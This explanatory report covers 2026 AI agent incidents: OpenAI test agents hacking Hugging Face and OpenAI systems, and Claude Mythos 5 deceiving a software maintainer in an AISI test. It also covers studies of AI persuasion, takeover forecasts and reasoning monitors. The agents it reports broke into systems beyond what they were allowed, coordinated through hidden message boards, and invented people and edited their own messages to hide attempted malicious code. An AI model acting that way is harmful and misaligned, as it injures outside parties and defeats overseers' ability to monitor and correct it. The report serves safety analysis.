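| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices agents leaving messages and reaching the internet |
| 4–8 July | Agents overload a shared service; OpenAI investigates and rebuilds it, which erases their messages |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents find passwords and break into Hugging Face |
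| 12 July | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alarm at OpenAI leads the company to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and says so publicly |

Sixty-eight days passed between the first note and the alarm that led OpenAI to stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The people who handled the overloaded service in early July did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some of them in May. They fixed the service and let the tests resume.

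According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. It locked the agents out a week before OpenAI established whose they were. The incident shows that people can use AI to defend themselves, and that a response can work before anyone has identified the attacker.

People won, but partly by luck. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but thinks some outside process probably ended them, since they had not been discussing any shared deadline. When Hugging Face closed its systems the next day, it faced a much weaker group. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their access had failed, guessed that the service was overloaded or under maintenance,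 and decided to wait.

Meanwhile, from 13 to 19 July, agents worked their way into OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a group of its research computers. Unlike Hugging Face, OpenAI could still stop the agents by ending the tests, because they were running on its machines.

### Claude Mythos 5 in a British test

A second case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

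In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no evidence of harm, but says that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on people's vigilance rather than on any technical barrier.

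The conditions made misconduct easier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and run it without the usual safeguards against hacking. Nobody had told the model not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear to have no legitimate solution, although Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge legitimately.

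The agent's misconduct began on 25 July and went unnoticed for up to three days, until the institute's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

Mythos 5 may have thought the people it deceived were part of the exercise. In August the institute had mixed evidence on this, and could not say how likely such behaviour was outside tests like this one. If the model took the scenario for fiction, it might behave better once it knew the people were real. But an agent with internet access can do just as much harm if it mistakes real people for characters in a test.

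Other companies had similar accidents. Anthropic reports four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. An evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation but had connected it to the internet by mistake. A later search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, found no other case as serious. Meta disclosed a comparable error with one of its models. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but that in every case nobody was monitoring the tests.

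### Can AI talk people into helping it?

The software maintainer did not give in to Mythos 5, but many takeover arguments assume that an AI could find people who would. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, a participant rated a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The chats in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

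| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for them. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them and a tool that showed what that AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

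The AI's advantage came from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, but accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

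In the fourth experiment, participants had a conversation and could then give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking about the charity with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking about it with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests, though giving a small sum to charity is very different from helping an AI escape.

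Most of the effect on opinions also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. This fading would matter little to an agent that needed an engineer to do one thing immediately, but an agent that needed loyal supporters for years would have to keep persuading them.

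These participants had agreed to have a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when a chatbot hides its purpose. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then divided the voters at random into three groups for eight more weeks:

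- One group used the normal chatbot.
- The second used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.
- The third used the normal chatbot and, at the end, had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against the user's view.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, hidden persuasion had a detectable effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

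Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the second group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. If those people did not change their views, the chatbot's passing remarks shifted the others' views by about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.6), about a sixth of the 0.36 for the open conversation.

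This is good evidence that a chatbot could not easily change a whole population's views without anyone noticing. It is weaker evidence about a takeover, because an agent may need to persuade only a few people. A company's AI assistant could openly advise an engineer about equipment every day, without waiting for the subject to come up. Neither study tested whether an AI could persuade somebody to break a rule at work.

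An agent that asked strangers for help would also risk exposure. If each person it approached had a 1% chance of helping and a 10% chance of reporting it, its chance of finding a helper before anyone reported it would be 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%. That chance would be much higher if the agent could work out in advance whom to ask.

### Amodei's warning about the internet

In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that AI could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The warning is easier to take seriously after the July incidents, in which agents got into the systems of two technology companies within days. OpenAI expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to have similar abilities soon.

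But breaking into a network is easier than holding it while its owners try to take it back. The internet has no central switch, which makes it hard for governments to shut down and would also make it hard for an AI to seize. The AI would have to gain and keep control of many networks with different owners and equipment. It could do enormous damage with only some of them, so people might disagree about whether the prediction had come true.

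An AI that controlled most of the internet would still need the electricity and repairs that people provide, so Amodei's warning is about something less than a takeover. It does not conflict with Christiano's estimate in November that the chance of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

### Would people contain a stronger system?

None of the seven incidents at Hugging Face, AISI, Anthropic and Meta led to a lasting loss of control. This is encouraging, but seven is a small number. Even if each incident independently had a 35% chance of leading to a lasting loss of control, all seven would end safely about 5% of the time. The record also includes only incidents that somebody noticed.

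The test conditions probably exaggerate the danger from the models that companies sell. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. But companies run their products far more often than their tests. If an agent misbehaved in one task in a million, a billion tasks would produce about 1,000 incidents.

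OpenAI calculates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company had already improved the system using lessons from the incident when it ran it on these records, so this was an easier test than detecting something new. The system also depends on agents writing their plans in their reasoning. The agents in July did so freely, perhaps because they thought the scoring program did not check it.

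Other things that helped people in July could also change. The agents aimed only to pass a test, ran on machines their developer controlled, and made little effort to hide from people. A more capable agent that cared about its reward over many years would have reason to pursue broader aims, move to machines outside its developer's control, and try harder to hide.

Defenders are learning too, and OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models during all training and testing in which they can use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If such a rule had been in force and the monitor had worked, the July agents would have had minutes to act instead of days. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators nevertheless called the attack "a major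 warning shot" and said it might be the last.
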